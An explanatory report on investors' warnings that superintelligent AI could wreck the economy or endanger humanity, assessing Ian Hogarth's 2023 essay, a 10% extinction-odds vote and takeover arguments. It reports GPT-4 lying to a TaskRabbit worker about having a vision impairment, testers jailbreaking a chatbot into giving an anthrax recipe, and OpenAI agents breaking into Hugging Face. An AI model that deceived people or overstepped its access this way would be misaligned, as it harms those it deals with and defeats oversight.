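# Investors' warnings that superintelligent AI could threaten the economy or humanity

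## What are investors warning about when they warn about superintelligence?

Since 2023, some professional investors have publicly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could wreck economies or even end human life. Some own part of the companies that build AI, while others trade those companies' shares or sell research to people who do. They usually warn about superintelligence, a kind of machine that does not exist yet but that several companies are trying to build. The dangers they describe differ widely. One investor may mean human extinction and another a fall in the stock market, but journalists often describe both as AI doom.

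### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. A system that could audit a company's accounts, plan a drug trial and learn an unfamiliar trade from its manuals would probably qualify, but a chess program would not, however well it plays. The definition is imprecise. Ian Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) uses a slightly stricter one, which also expects AGI to produce new scientific knowledge.

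A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best people in almost every field. In 2017 a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, beat Ke Jie, the world champion of the board game Go, who remarked that it had become "like a god of Go". That program could only play Go, but a superintelligence would have a similar lead over people in physics, military planning and persuasion. Hogarth calls such a system "God-like AI", and his definition includes the ability to learn without supervision and change the world around it.

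Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers and users intend. Hogarth borrows an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic, specifying that the by-products must be non-toxic and must not harm fish. The system invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everybody suffocates. This happens because the users left something out of their instructions, not because the system was malicious or got the chemistry wrong. Everyday alignment work is much tamer, such as when OpenAI's alignment researchers trained its GPT-4 model to refuse questions about how to self-harm.

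An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The definition includes a world that machines run forever, with every human alive but unable to change anything, but excludes a war that kills a billion people and leaves the rest able to rebuild. Investors often use "existential" to mean only a risk of bankruptcy. The hedge fund manager Leopold Aschenbrenner was referring to his fund's survival when he promised clients in November 2026 "existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never", a line that Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*. Greg Jensen, in *Understanding AI’s More Dangerous Phase*, was referring to software companies when he wrote of "existential risks to other sectors like software".

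Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, rewrites the training code so that the same chips yield a stronger model. The stronger model then finds the next improvement sooner. This loop is the main reason some forecasters expect the step from useful software to superintelligence to take a couple of years instead of several decades. Whether the loop keeps accelerating or stalls depends on how much of the research AI can take over and how soon chips and electricity run short.

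As of December 2026 nobody has built a superintelligence, but AI agents already write code, run experiments and analyze results at the companies with the most capable models. The Tencent writer 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, reported figures from Aschenbrenner's letter showing that engineers at Anthropic each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, and that OpenAI's research staff get about eight days of agents' work for every day of their own. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, found that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

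### Who is speaking, and what they are in a position to know

Hogarth is an angel investor in Anthropic. Angel investors put their own money into young private companies, usually for a small share. Jensen, who helps run the investments of the hedge fund firm Bridgewater Associates, was an early investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA* (2026). Such investors also get to know the people building AI. Hogarth knows many of the leading figures personally, and he writes that many of them admit in private that they have no way yet to slow down together. His account is useful because few of them were likely to say this publicly, but it is evidence only of what they believe. A small shareholder normally has no right to examine an unreleased model, and examining one might not settle much, since Hogarth says the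 people who make these systems do not fully understand how they work.

A venture capitalist does something similar with other people's money, through a fund that buys into many start-ups and often takes a seat on their boards. Hogarth is also a venture capitalist. He launched the fund Plural in 2021 and has backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014. Venture capitalists see start-ups' budgets, their hiring and which pitches get funded, so Hogarth is well placed to know how other investors view alignment research, which he reports he struggled to persuade them to pay for. The pitches are a less reliable source of information, because founders write them to raise money. A venture capitalist may hear a hundred optimistic accounts a year of what the technology will soon do.

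Hedge fund managers pool money from rich clients and institutions and trade almost anything with it. They can borrow to make bigger bets, and they can sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. They are experts in prices, debt and timing, but what they know about AI is often secondhand. Paul Tudor Jones, founder of Tudor Investment, is the clearest example. In May 2025 he went on television and repeated what four AI developers had said at a private conference. Axios' *Paul Tudor Jones issues warnings about AI, tariffs* noted that he was vague about their reasoning. Jensen has more direct experience, because by his account Bridgewater is among the most advanced users of AI in finance. But heavy use of today's tools teaches a firm little about how a far more capable system would behave.

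Aschenbrenner does not fit the pattern. As a former OpenAI researcher, he has seen a frontier developer from the inside. *As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old’s $1.5 billion hedge fund* (Goldman, 2025) describes how he turned his widely read essay on the future of AI into the investment thesis of a hedge fund. He now stands to gain or lose a great deal of money on his forecast.

Some warnings come from firms that sell research to investors, such as Citrini Research. Its founder, James van Geelen, co-wrote a scenario, widely shared in early 2026, of an economic crisis in 2028. StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* summarizes an interview about it. A firm like this works mostly from public information and its own reasoning. Unlike a forecast, a scenario traces what would follow if certain things happened, and unless the writers attach a probability, readers cannot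 tell how likely they think it is.

Published research does not reveal how its publisher is investing, either. According to the small print under Jensen's notes, Bridgewater's actual positions "may, and often will, vary" from the conclusions.

### Three claims that get run together

Some investors say AI could kill or overpower people. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, distinguishes the near-term danger of people misusing AI from the longer-term danger of AI systems "taking over", in an interview quoted in *Oppenheimer, Inc* (Galloway, 2026). Jones seems to have had misuse in mind, since he mentioned "biohacking" and "weapons". The developers he heard agreed that there was a 10% chance of AI destroying half of humanity within 20 years. That would be the worst event in history, but on the definition above it would be an existential risk only if the surviving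 half could never recover. Jensen was talking about takeover when he told Bloomberg in September 2026 that if people can create a smarter intelligence with goals of its own, "the rest follows logically", as *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People* (McIntyre, 2026) reported. He also compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic, and predicted that nobody would act until AI had started killing people, according to 东方财富网's *桥水基金高管：或许要“闹出人命后”人类才会出手遏制AI* (2026).

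A separate warning is that AI could damage the economy even if it does what its owners want, because it would do people's jobs for less money, causing lost wages and ruined businesses. The Citrini scenario describes this kind of harm. Ray Dalio, Bridgewater's founder, gave a similar warning in September 2025, saying that AI and humanoid robots would greatly widen inequality and that governments would need to redistribute wealth (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Ray Dalio calls for wealth ‘redistribution policy’*). Aschenbrenner expects the same process to leave more than 400 of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, with little value.

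The remaining warning is that companies are spending so much to build AI that the race could end in a financial crash, whatever the technology turns out to do. Jensen made this case in December 2025 in *The AI Boom Has Reached a More Dangerous Phase*. He argued that the big technology firms had mostly paid for the early building with their own cash, but that the next stage would need huge sums from outsiders. AI already accounted for about a third of that year's growth in the US economy, so a downturn in AI would also hurt people who had never bought technology shares. A few weeks later, he expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest a combined $650 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025.

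A bubble is a market where prices have risen beyond what profits could justify. Dalio says it bursts when people convert their wealth into money, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Dalio Sees AI Bubble Bursting as Wealth Is Converted Into Money* (2026). Someone with a million dollars in shares cannot pay a tax bill with them, so they have to sell. If many owners need cash in the same month, the price drops, and everyone still holding the shares is poorer too.

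### Where the claims pull against each other

Someone who owns shares in both an AI developer and an ordinary software company could lose money whether AI succeeds or disappoints. If AI works as well as its builders hope, the software company may lose its customers. If AI disappoints, the developer's shares collapse, though the software company is probably fine. Jensen argued in an early 2026 note that AI developers cannot justify their valuations without enormous future profits, and that "some, if not most" of those will come out of other companies' profits. Different people lose in each case, and the remedies also differ, since income support for displaced workers does not help a lender whose data center stands empty.

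A crash could also happen even if AI succeeds. In his December note, Jensen listed several ways the building boom could go wrong, though he thought none of them was the most likely outcome. One was that progress in language models, the technology behind chatbots, could stall. Another was a breakthrough in how computing power is supplied, which would advance the technology but make the new data centers obsolete, with terrible results for whoever had paid for them. In September 2024 he had argued that the greatest bubbles need a transformational technology, according to Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence*.

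The internet is the obvious precedent for an AI bubble. The Nasdaq share index rose 86% in 1999 and by October 2002 had fallen 77% from its peak, yet the web still changed the world. *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio* (Pringle, 2026) gives these figures and reports Dalio's view that AI will be both a huge boost to productivity and a bubble with "devastating effects on many people". A bubble warning is mostly about what investors paid and when they will need the money back. It is weak evidence of how powerful AI will become, and it is no reason to worry less about the other dangers.

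Some people see a market crash as a way to avoid an AI catastrophe, because developers with less money would buy fewer chips and train smaller models. Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against American mortgages was the subject of the book and film *The Big Short*, said in September 2026 that he hoped, for humanity's sake, that markets would crash and stop OpenAI and Anthropic from selling shares to the public. IBTimes UK's *Big Short's Michael Burry Hopes Markets Crash to Stop 'Skynet IPO'* (2026) reports his remarks. Skynet is the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and an IPO is a company's first public sale of shares.

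However, Jensen observed in early 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI needed to release major products to persuade investors to fund them, which suggests that a developer short of cash might hurry instead of slowing down. In a July talk, Bridgewater's *A Critical Time for AI* (2026), he raised both growing safety risks and a coming "crunch for capital" at the same companies.

People who fear an AI takeover and people who fear mass unemployment agree that AI will be very capable, but they disagree about who will control it. Unemployment on that scale requires employers who control the machines and keep the proceeds, and a takeover would leave those employers controlling nothing. The difference matters when inferring an investor's beliefs from a portfolio, because shares in an AI developer pay off handsomely if the machines put everybody else out of business but are worth nothing if no courts are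 left to enforce ownership.

### The main warnings by date

| Date | Speaker | Position and stake in AI | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Ian Hogarth | Venture capitalist; angel investor in Anthropic | "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it | Hogarth |
| May 2025 | Paul Tudor Jones | Hedge fund manager, relaying AI developers | 10% chance that AI destroys half of humanity within 20 years | Axios |
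| September 2025 | Ray Dalio | Founder of Bridgewater; sold his last stake in it in 2025 | AI and robots will greatly widen inequality | Lichtenberg |
| December 2025 | Greg Jensen | Bridgewater; early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic | The spending boom is more dangerous and may become a bubble | Jensen |
| February 2026 | Citrini Research | Sells research to investors | Rapid AI progress could bring an economic crisis in 2028 | StationLM |
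| September 11, 2026 | Greg Jensen | As above | AI could wipe out humanity | McIntyre |
| September 22, 2026 | Ray Dalio | As above | AI will raise productivity and also feed a devastating bubble | Pringle |
| September 30, 2026 | Michael Burry | Investor famous for betting against US mortgages | A crash that stopped the AI share sales would help humanity | IBTimes UK |
| November 24, 2026 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Hedge fund manager; Anthropic is the fund's largest private holding | Superintelligence in 2028, with most companies losing their value on the way | Dina |

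## What did Ian Hogarth argue in 2023, and how have his claims fared?

Ian Hogarth's essay appeared in the *Financial Times* on April 13, 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. It opens at a dinner in London that February, where Hogarth asked an AI researcher how far away AGI was. The researcher said it was possible "from now onwards". Hogarth asked whether the researcher should warn people, and the man seemed torn. At home, Hogarth thought about his four-year-old and grew angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight.

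He was criticizing his own circle, having backed dozens of AI start-ups and spent five years writing an annual survey of the field, *State of AI*, with another investor, Nathan Benaich. In an interview for TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he said that spending time with the people building these companies had taught him things about the future that the public could not see. Others also used his name for superintelligence. In December 2023, Omaar (2023), a policy analyst, told a US Senate forum that most doomsday scenarios start from what Hogarth had called "God-like AI".

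### Why he thought the companies had no safe plan

Hogarth began by saying that the computing power developers used to train AI models, usually called compute, had increased a hundred-million-fold in ten years, which is a little over sixfold a year. In 2012, the only start-up aiming at AGI was DeepMind, which received $23 million of funding. By 2023, at least eight organizations had raised $20 billion between them.

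Hogarth argued that understanding of AI had not kept up with its development. He wrote that developers grow these systems more than they program them, and that abilities arrive in jumps, so a model with ten times the compute or data may suddenly behave very differently. He contrasted this with the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Before the test, physicists asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Emil Konopinski and others on the Manhattan Project were able to show that this was almost impossible. Nobody could do the same for a large language model, because the theory did not exist. The lack of a theory is a good reason for caution, but it does not show how likely a disaster is.

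Few people were working on the problem, either. *State of AI* had counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the main AGI companies in 2021, making up about 2% of the staff at DeepMind, 7% at OpenAI and 42% at Anthropic. Hogarth thought Anthropic was "locked in the same race" despite its higher share. The figures were two years old when he used them, and Anthropic was brand new in 2021, so its 42% may have been no more people than OpenAI's 7%. The percentages do show that DeepMind and OpenAI had most of their staff on other work.

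Hogarth had talked to many of the people racing to build superintelligent AI even though they thought it might kill everyone, and he gave three motives. They sincerely believed that success would be wonderful for humanity, they had persuaded themselves that the outcome would be better if their own organization was in control, and they wanted a place in history. He quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said that scientists find the "glitter" of nuclear weapons irresistible.

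Private emails that came out in a court case have since supported the second motive. Hogarth (2024) quoted several in *How can Europe build its first trillion dollar start-up?* In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that year. Google already owned DeepMind, and by 2016 Musk was telling his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". These people responded to their fear of the technology and of each other by building it faster.

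Hogarth wrote that he understood why people wanted to believe in AI's potential. His younger sister, a doctor, had died of a brain tumor in 2015 while the family hoped for a new treatment. He still thought the risks of continuing to develop AI without proper governance were too high.

### The evidence from GPT-4

Two of the essay's most memorable facts concern GPT-4, and neither is quite as strong as it looked in April 2023.

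Hogarth used the American bar exam, which would-be lawyers have to pass, as an example of AI abilities jumping with scale. He reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10% and its successor, GPT-4, in the top 10%. The top-10% figure came from OpenAI. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that it seemed to depend on a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Against first-time candidates, he put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. A fairer comparison would presumably lower GPT-3.5's rank as well, but it was already near the bottom, so the jump was still large.

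The other was an experiment with TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a Captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal what it was and answered that it had a vision impairment. Hogarth gave this as an example of models starting to deceive people.

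The exchange took place, but GPT-4 had a lot of help. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reviewed the testers' own account in *Did GPT-4 Hire And Then Lie To a Task Rabbit Worker to Solve a CAPTCHA?* (2023). GPT-4 could not use the web, so a person did that for it, and the testers had pointed it toward TaskRabbit. GPT-4 does seem to have come up with the lie itself. The experiment is decent evidence that a model will produce a lie when that helps with its task, but poor evidence that GPT-4 could have planned and carried out a deception alone. OpenAI reported at the time that the same testers had found it ineffective at copying itself or gathering resources.

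A less famous claim in the essay has held up better. Hogarth called most alignment work so far cosmetic, because it hid bad behavior from the public without removing it, and determined testers could always get past it. He has since helped to found Britain's AI Security Institute, which employs such testers. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A reporter watched four of them try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused at first, but gave them a recipe after they sent it thousands of automated prompts. The team needed about six hours to break the newest version of ChatGPT. That much expert work is a real obstacle for an amateur, so the safeguards have some value, but three more years of research had not closed the gap that Hogarth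 described.

### The Island and the other remedies

Hogarth wanted strict rules for attempts to build God-like AI and looser rules for narrowly useful AI, and he took both models from biology. The strict rules were modeled on those for gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study what it might do. The laboratory work itself is dangerous, even if it never leads to a product, so governments restrict the experiments and have sometimes halted them. The looser rules were modeled on those for new medicines, which companies may develop freely but must put through clinical trials before selling.

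He called his version of the strict regime "the Island". Experts trying to build God-like AI would work in one highly secure facility, with computers physically cut off from outside networks. Trying to build it anywhere else would be a crime. A system could be sold outside the Island only once it was "provably safe". Hogarth knew that this sounded like *Jurassic Park*. His real-world model was Cern, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which governments have run together for almost 70 years without a profit motive. He wanted a practical plan to turn the leading AI companies into something like Cern.

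The weakest part of the scheme is the condition that a system be proven safe before it leaves the Island. If the science is as primitive as Hogarth says, nobody can prove that a God-like system is safe, and nobody knows when that will change. In practice the Island would be a ban on selling such systems, with research continuing inside. That may be a sensible policy, but investors and governments would be much less likely to accept it than a safety check. Governments also had an easier task with Cern, because no company was making money from particle collisions when they took them on.

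Someone would also have to decide, before training starts, which projects belong on the Island, since Hogarth argues that new abilities appear without warning. The obvious method is to set a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act uses a similar threshold to pick out models for extra scrutiny. But the number of models over any fixed threshold rises fast. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, examined a threshold about five times as high as GPT-4's training compute. The first model to pass it came out in February 2025, and if recent trends continue, more than 200 will have done so by the start of 2030. Isolating that many projects would be hard. Regulators could keep raising the threshold, but they would then have to assume that an amount of compute they considered dangerous a year earlier had become safe.

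Hogarth's other proposals needed much less agreement between countries. Legislators could question AI leaders under oath about when they expected to build God-like AI, ask for a full record of the security problems in current models, and have independent experts cross-examine the leaders. Employees could ask their bosses the same questions. He also urged the companies to coordinate or merge, and pointed out that OpenAI had said in its charter that it was willing to "merge and assist". He had already signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

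### The hundredfold jump that came late

The essay's central claim is that God-like AI could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Hogarth gave no date and said it was exceptionally difficult to predict when such a system would arrive, so events up to December 2026 can't prove him wrong. Some of his supporting claims are easier to check.

Hogarth's most precise claim was that models trained in 2024 would use as much as 100 times the compute of the largest models of April 2023. Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 21 trillion trillion FLOP, so Hogarth's upper figure comes to about 2,100 trillion trillion.

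| Model | Released | Training compute (trillion trillion FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 2024 | 38 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 2024 | 38 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 64 | 3 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 460 | 22 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 500 | 24 |
| Hogarth's upper figure | trained in 2024 | 2,100 | 100 |

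Several of these numbers are rough because, when a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates them from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is far too small to account for the forecast's miss. Even on the most generous interpretation, which includes Grok-3 because xAI must have done much of the work on it in 2024, the model got less than a quarter of the way to the forecast level.

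Hogarth expected growth in compute to speed up, but it continued at the old rate. Compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would have grown 22-fold in the 23 months between the releases of GPT-4 and Grok-3, which matches the increase xAI achieved. The hundredfold increase Hogarth expected between GPT-4's release and the end of 2024 would have required nearly fourteenfold growth a year. He probably based his figure on the jumps between versions of GPT, since he wrote of "GPT-5 scale models" arriving on that schedule. Each version had been roughly 100 times as large as the one before, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out.

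There were not enough chips for a training run 100 times as large as GPT-4's. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Newer chips were about three times as powerful, but the larger run would still have needed about 800,000 of them for months. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and it needed many of those to serve its customers and run experiments.

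Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the time the original took, and that Colossus 2, a data center in Tennessee, would probably more than double that by the end of 2026. On those figures, the equipment for a run the size of Hogarth's jump arrived about two years late. The researcher You did not expect a new run of even half that size until 2027.

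Meanwhile, developers had put more effort into what happens after the main training, above all into teaching models to reason through a problem step by step. For a while this gave gains similar to those from a larger main training run, at a tiny fraction of the cost. GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. So Hogarth was wrong about the compute but right to expect a run of new abilities. By the spring of 2026, the AI Security Institute was testing models on a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, and the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

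### China

Hogarth thought China was unlikely to get to AGI first, though American and European researchers often told him that they had to keep going because it might. He judged that restrictions by the US and its allies on sales of the most advanced chips left China in no position to get ahead of DeepMind or OpenAI. He also doubted that the Chinese Communist Party would let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping.

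His claim about chips has held up as he worded it. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a study of a Huawei data center at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that has an estimated 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2. This compares two sites, not two countries, but a fourteen-to-one gap would be hard to explain if the restrictions had made no difference.

However, China was still in the race, though many readers will have taken Hogarth to mean otherwise. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus used 36 trillion trillion FLOP, more than GPT-4 and nearly as much as GPT-4o, and that ByteDance's Doubao-pro also used more than GPT-4. Compute is also a worse guide to the gap than it was in 2023, because methods that need less compute help whoever has fewer chips. Transformer cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of surprising improvement on limited compute.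 The researchers' argument for hurrying requires only a rival close enough to worry the leader, even if that rival is too far behind to overtake it.

### The closing window

Hogarth told governments that they had a window "through 2023" to take control by regulating access to the most advanced hardware. He reasoned that the big companies were waiting for new chips that year and would start training far more powerful models once they had them. By the end of the year, no government had required its own AI companies to get permission to use such chips.

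By Hogarth's own reasoning, governments had not missed their chance to regulate, because the giant training runs that were supposed to end it didn't happen in 2024. Regulation even got easier in one respect, because there would have been very few buildings to inspect. In late 2025 Transformer reported that xAI's data center in Memphis was probably the only single site big enough for a run about 50 times GPT-4's size. But some progress came from methods that need less computing power, so controlling the largest training runs would give a government less control over progress than Hogarth assumed.

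In an interview recorded in June 2026 and summarized by Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, was still discussing whether governments should slow AI development. He thought superintelligence could come within two to three years and that the companies' alignment plans might work, but he said compelling evidence was lacking. Hogarth's deadline was wrong, but someone who shares Irving's view still has reason to worry.

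### The race and the catastrophe

Near the end of the essay, Hogarth predicted that the race would continue and that it would probably take "a major misuse event — a catastrophe" to wake up the public and governments. The race did continue, but the rest of his prediction started to go wrong within two months. Without any catastrophe, the British government put Hogarth himself in charge of a new AI safety team with £100 million to spend, after the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, who told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. By 2026, Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and several other countries had set up similar institutes.

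Those bodies study AI, and a government can be concerned enough to study AI without being ready to stop it. The British institute has no power to regulate, and the companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models. If Hogarth meant that only a disaster would make governments halt the race, it is too early to tell whether he was right. Greg Jensen of Bridgewater made nearly the same prediction in September 2026. No disaster on the scale Hogarth had in mind has happened yet, though in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

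He also guessed that the AI leaders who admitted in private that they could not yet slow down together would sincerely welcome governments stepping in. Readers could not check this in 2023. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that several AI chief executives began publicly calling for a slowdown in September 2026, after a leading researcher resigned from Anthropic. That fits what he said he had heard in private, although calling for a slowdown is much easier for an executive than actually slowing down. China dismissed the idea as a Cold War tactic, so the agreement between countries that the Island requires looks no closer than it did in 2023.

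### What Hogarth has said since

In office, Hogarth publicly shifted his focus to near-term risks, telling TIME in September 2023 that his team would give them priority. Tools that help people write software would also help them carry out cyberattacks, and AI could make it easier to design dangerous germs. He thought a government could contribute here on a modest budget, because safety research costs much less than training a leading model. In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, a name meant to reflect "serious AI risks with security implications", according to SC Magazine UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*. Hogarth has thus spent most of his time in government on dangers that don't require the God-like AI he warned about, though this is consistent with his essay, which called for work on present and future harms together.

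His next big essay for the *Financial Times*, in November 2024, does not mention extinction and is harder to reconcile with the first. In 2023 he had written that DeepMind "fired the starting gun on the race towards God-like AI". In 2024 he asked how Europe had lost its lead in that race, and regretted that DeepMind had sold itself to Google for £400 million in 2014 because no European investor was bold enough to keep it independent. He wanted experienced founders to fund riskier ideas and said regulation was not the core problem.

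Hogarth has been partly consistent. In 2023 he said he would stop investing in companies that add to the race, and *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, records that he later sold his Anthropic shares. Much of his 2024 essay is about fusion power and other technologies that his promise never covered. But an independent DeepMind with plenty of European money would have been one more company in the race. Hogarth could have argued that Britain would find it easier to supervise a company it had kept at home, but he did not do so in the essay, which is about wealth and economic growth.

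He was still the institute's chair in May 2026, when he told The New York Times that he believed in "the importance of getting the technology right" and that government had a role to play. This is much milder than the "deep fear" of 2023, but a serving official has reasons to be more restrained than an essayist. He has not retracted the earlier warning in any of these later statements.

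## Does the argument that AI could kill or overpower humanity hold up?

Hogarth did not say when God-like AI would arrive. In May 2025 Paul Tudor Jones repeated a forecast that included a date, a death toll and a probability. Greg Jensen argued in September 2026 that human extinction more or less follows from building something smarter than people, but he gave no numbers. 东方财富网 covered the two men in one story, but they were talking about different dangers, and their claims need different tests.

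### The vote behind the 10%

Jones heard the forecast at a private conference of 35 to 40 people, including one AI developer from each of the four largest AI companies. In one session, everyone had to take a side on the proposition that over two decades there is "a 10% chance that AI will kill 50% of humanity". That is Jones's wording in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC*, an unofficial transcript of his television appearance on May 6, 2025. He described the conference again in an April 2026 interview, which AdvisorAnalyst's *Paul Tudor Jones on AI Risk, Market Bubbles, and the Lessons* summarizes.

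Most of the guests rejected it. Jones told CNBC that "the vast majority of the room" moved to the side for people who disagreed. He said "six or seven of us" agreed, according to U.Today's *Billionaire Bitcoin Investor Paul Tudor Jones Says AI Could Wipe out Half* (2025). Axios reported that all four developers argued in favor. If they were among the six or seven, only two or three of the thirty-odd other guests, including Jones, agreed with them. He agreed because he had recently heard Elon Musk put the chance of AI annihilating humanity at 20%.

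Jones (2025) retold the story in *I've Spent My Life Measuring Risk*, an essay for TIME, writing that four of the top AI developers had agreed with the 10% figure but leaving out the majority, who disagreed. Marcellus, an Indian investment firm, quotes the passage at length.

The four developers knew far more about AI models than the other guests did, so their vote is some evidence. But AI could kill half of humanity only through some weapon, disease or collapse, and knowing how to train a model doesn't help much in judging how well hospitals would cope with a new virus. Taking sides is also a crude way to measure opinion, because a guest who put the chance at 3% would have stood with those who put it at zero. The conference followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so outsiders can't ask the four what they meant.

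One of them, a developer, did give a reason, saying that without guardrails AI would make it "infinitely easier to weaponize a viral epidemic". In that scenario, people do the killing with AI's help. Axios countered with biosecurity experts' view that AI could also spot an outbreak early. Either way, a figure that largely reflects the risk of misuse is poor evidence that AI will take over.

### What a 10% chance means here

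A 10% chance of disaster over 20 years works out to about 0.53% a year if the annual chance is constant. This is the hazard rate *h*, the chance that the disaster happens in a given year if it has not happened yet, and it solves (1 − *h*)²⁰ = 0.9. If the disaster would kill half of the world's 8.2 billion people, the expected loss is 410 million lives, or an average of about 20 million a year over the 20 years. That is a third as many people as now die each year from all causes. Each person's risk of dying in the disaster is about 0.26% a year, roughly the risk a 40-year-old American faces from all other causes combined.

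The risk is unlikely to be spread so evenly. If it stays close to zero for the first ten years, until much more capable systems exist, it has to average about 1.05% a year over the next ten to reach the same 10% total. If a risk of 0.53% a year continued for a century, the chance of disaster would reach 41%. Anyone who accepts the 10% figure still has to decide whether the danger passes after 2045 or continues. An Anthropic engineer whom McIntyre quotes put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, which is at least twice Jones's yearly rate and for a worse outcome.

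The 10% chance of AI killing half the population can only be a degree of belief, meaning that the believer would think nine to one fair odds for a bet on it. An insurer can price fire cover by counting burned houses, but this event has no past cases to count. A degree of belief can still deserve attention if the person holding it has forecast hundreds of ordinary events and about one in ten of those they called 10% likely happened. Jones did not mention any such record for the four developers.

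*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero. A reactor meltdown is not speculative, because several have happened and the only doubt is how often to expect one. More research might eventually show whether the risk from AI is real, but waiting will not help much. Someone who in May 2025 put the risk at a steady 0.53% a year would have given the world a 99% chance of reaching December 2026 unharmed, so the fact that it did is almost no evidence against that estimate.

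If the true chance is 1%, the expected loss is still 41 million lives, and a large safety program would still be worth paying for. Giving up AI's benefits altogether would be a much bigger sacrifice, so whether it makes sense depends heavily on the probability.

### Jensen's argument and its gaps

Jensen was speaking on *Odd Lots*, a Bloomberg podcast, on September 11, 2026, Gestión reported. He said that if people can create "an intelligence that's smarter than us", and it will "pursue its own goals", then "the rest follows logically". A few days later, Brumfiel (2026) wrote in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging. Jensen had already told clients in July that AI's growing abilities were a reason for regulation, according to Bridgewater.

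It does not follow from those two assumptions alone. Humans are smarter than crows and pursue goals of their own, and crows are doing fine. The great auk is extinct. What happens to the less intelligent party depends on what the more intelligent one wants and on what either side can do about it, so the argument needs five claims:

1. People can build an AI system smarter than themselves.
2. It will have goals of its own.
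3. Those goals will conflict with human survival.
4. It will be able to get its way when people resist.
5. Nobody will correct it in time.

Jensen's sentence assumes the first two claims and leaves out the rest. If each claim is about 63% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is 10% likely. At 80% each, the chain is 33% likely, and at 40% each, it is 1% likely. People who disagree moderately about every step can therefore reach very different overall estimates. None of these estimates covers misuse, where a person supplies the goal, so they understate the danger from AI as a whole.

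### Can people build it?

The best reason to think AI could surpass human intelligence is that human brains produce intelligence under physical limits that data centers don't have. A brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal. It would be odd if evolution had reached the upper limit of intelligence under those conditions.

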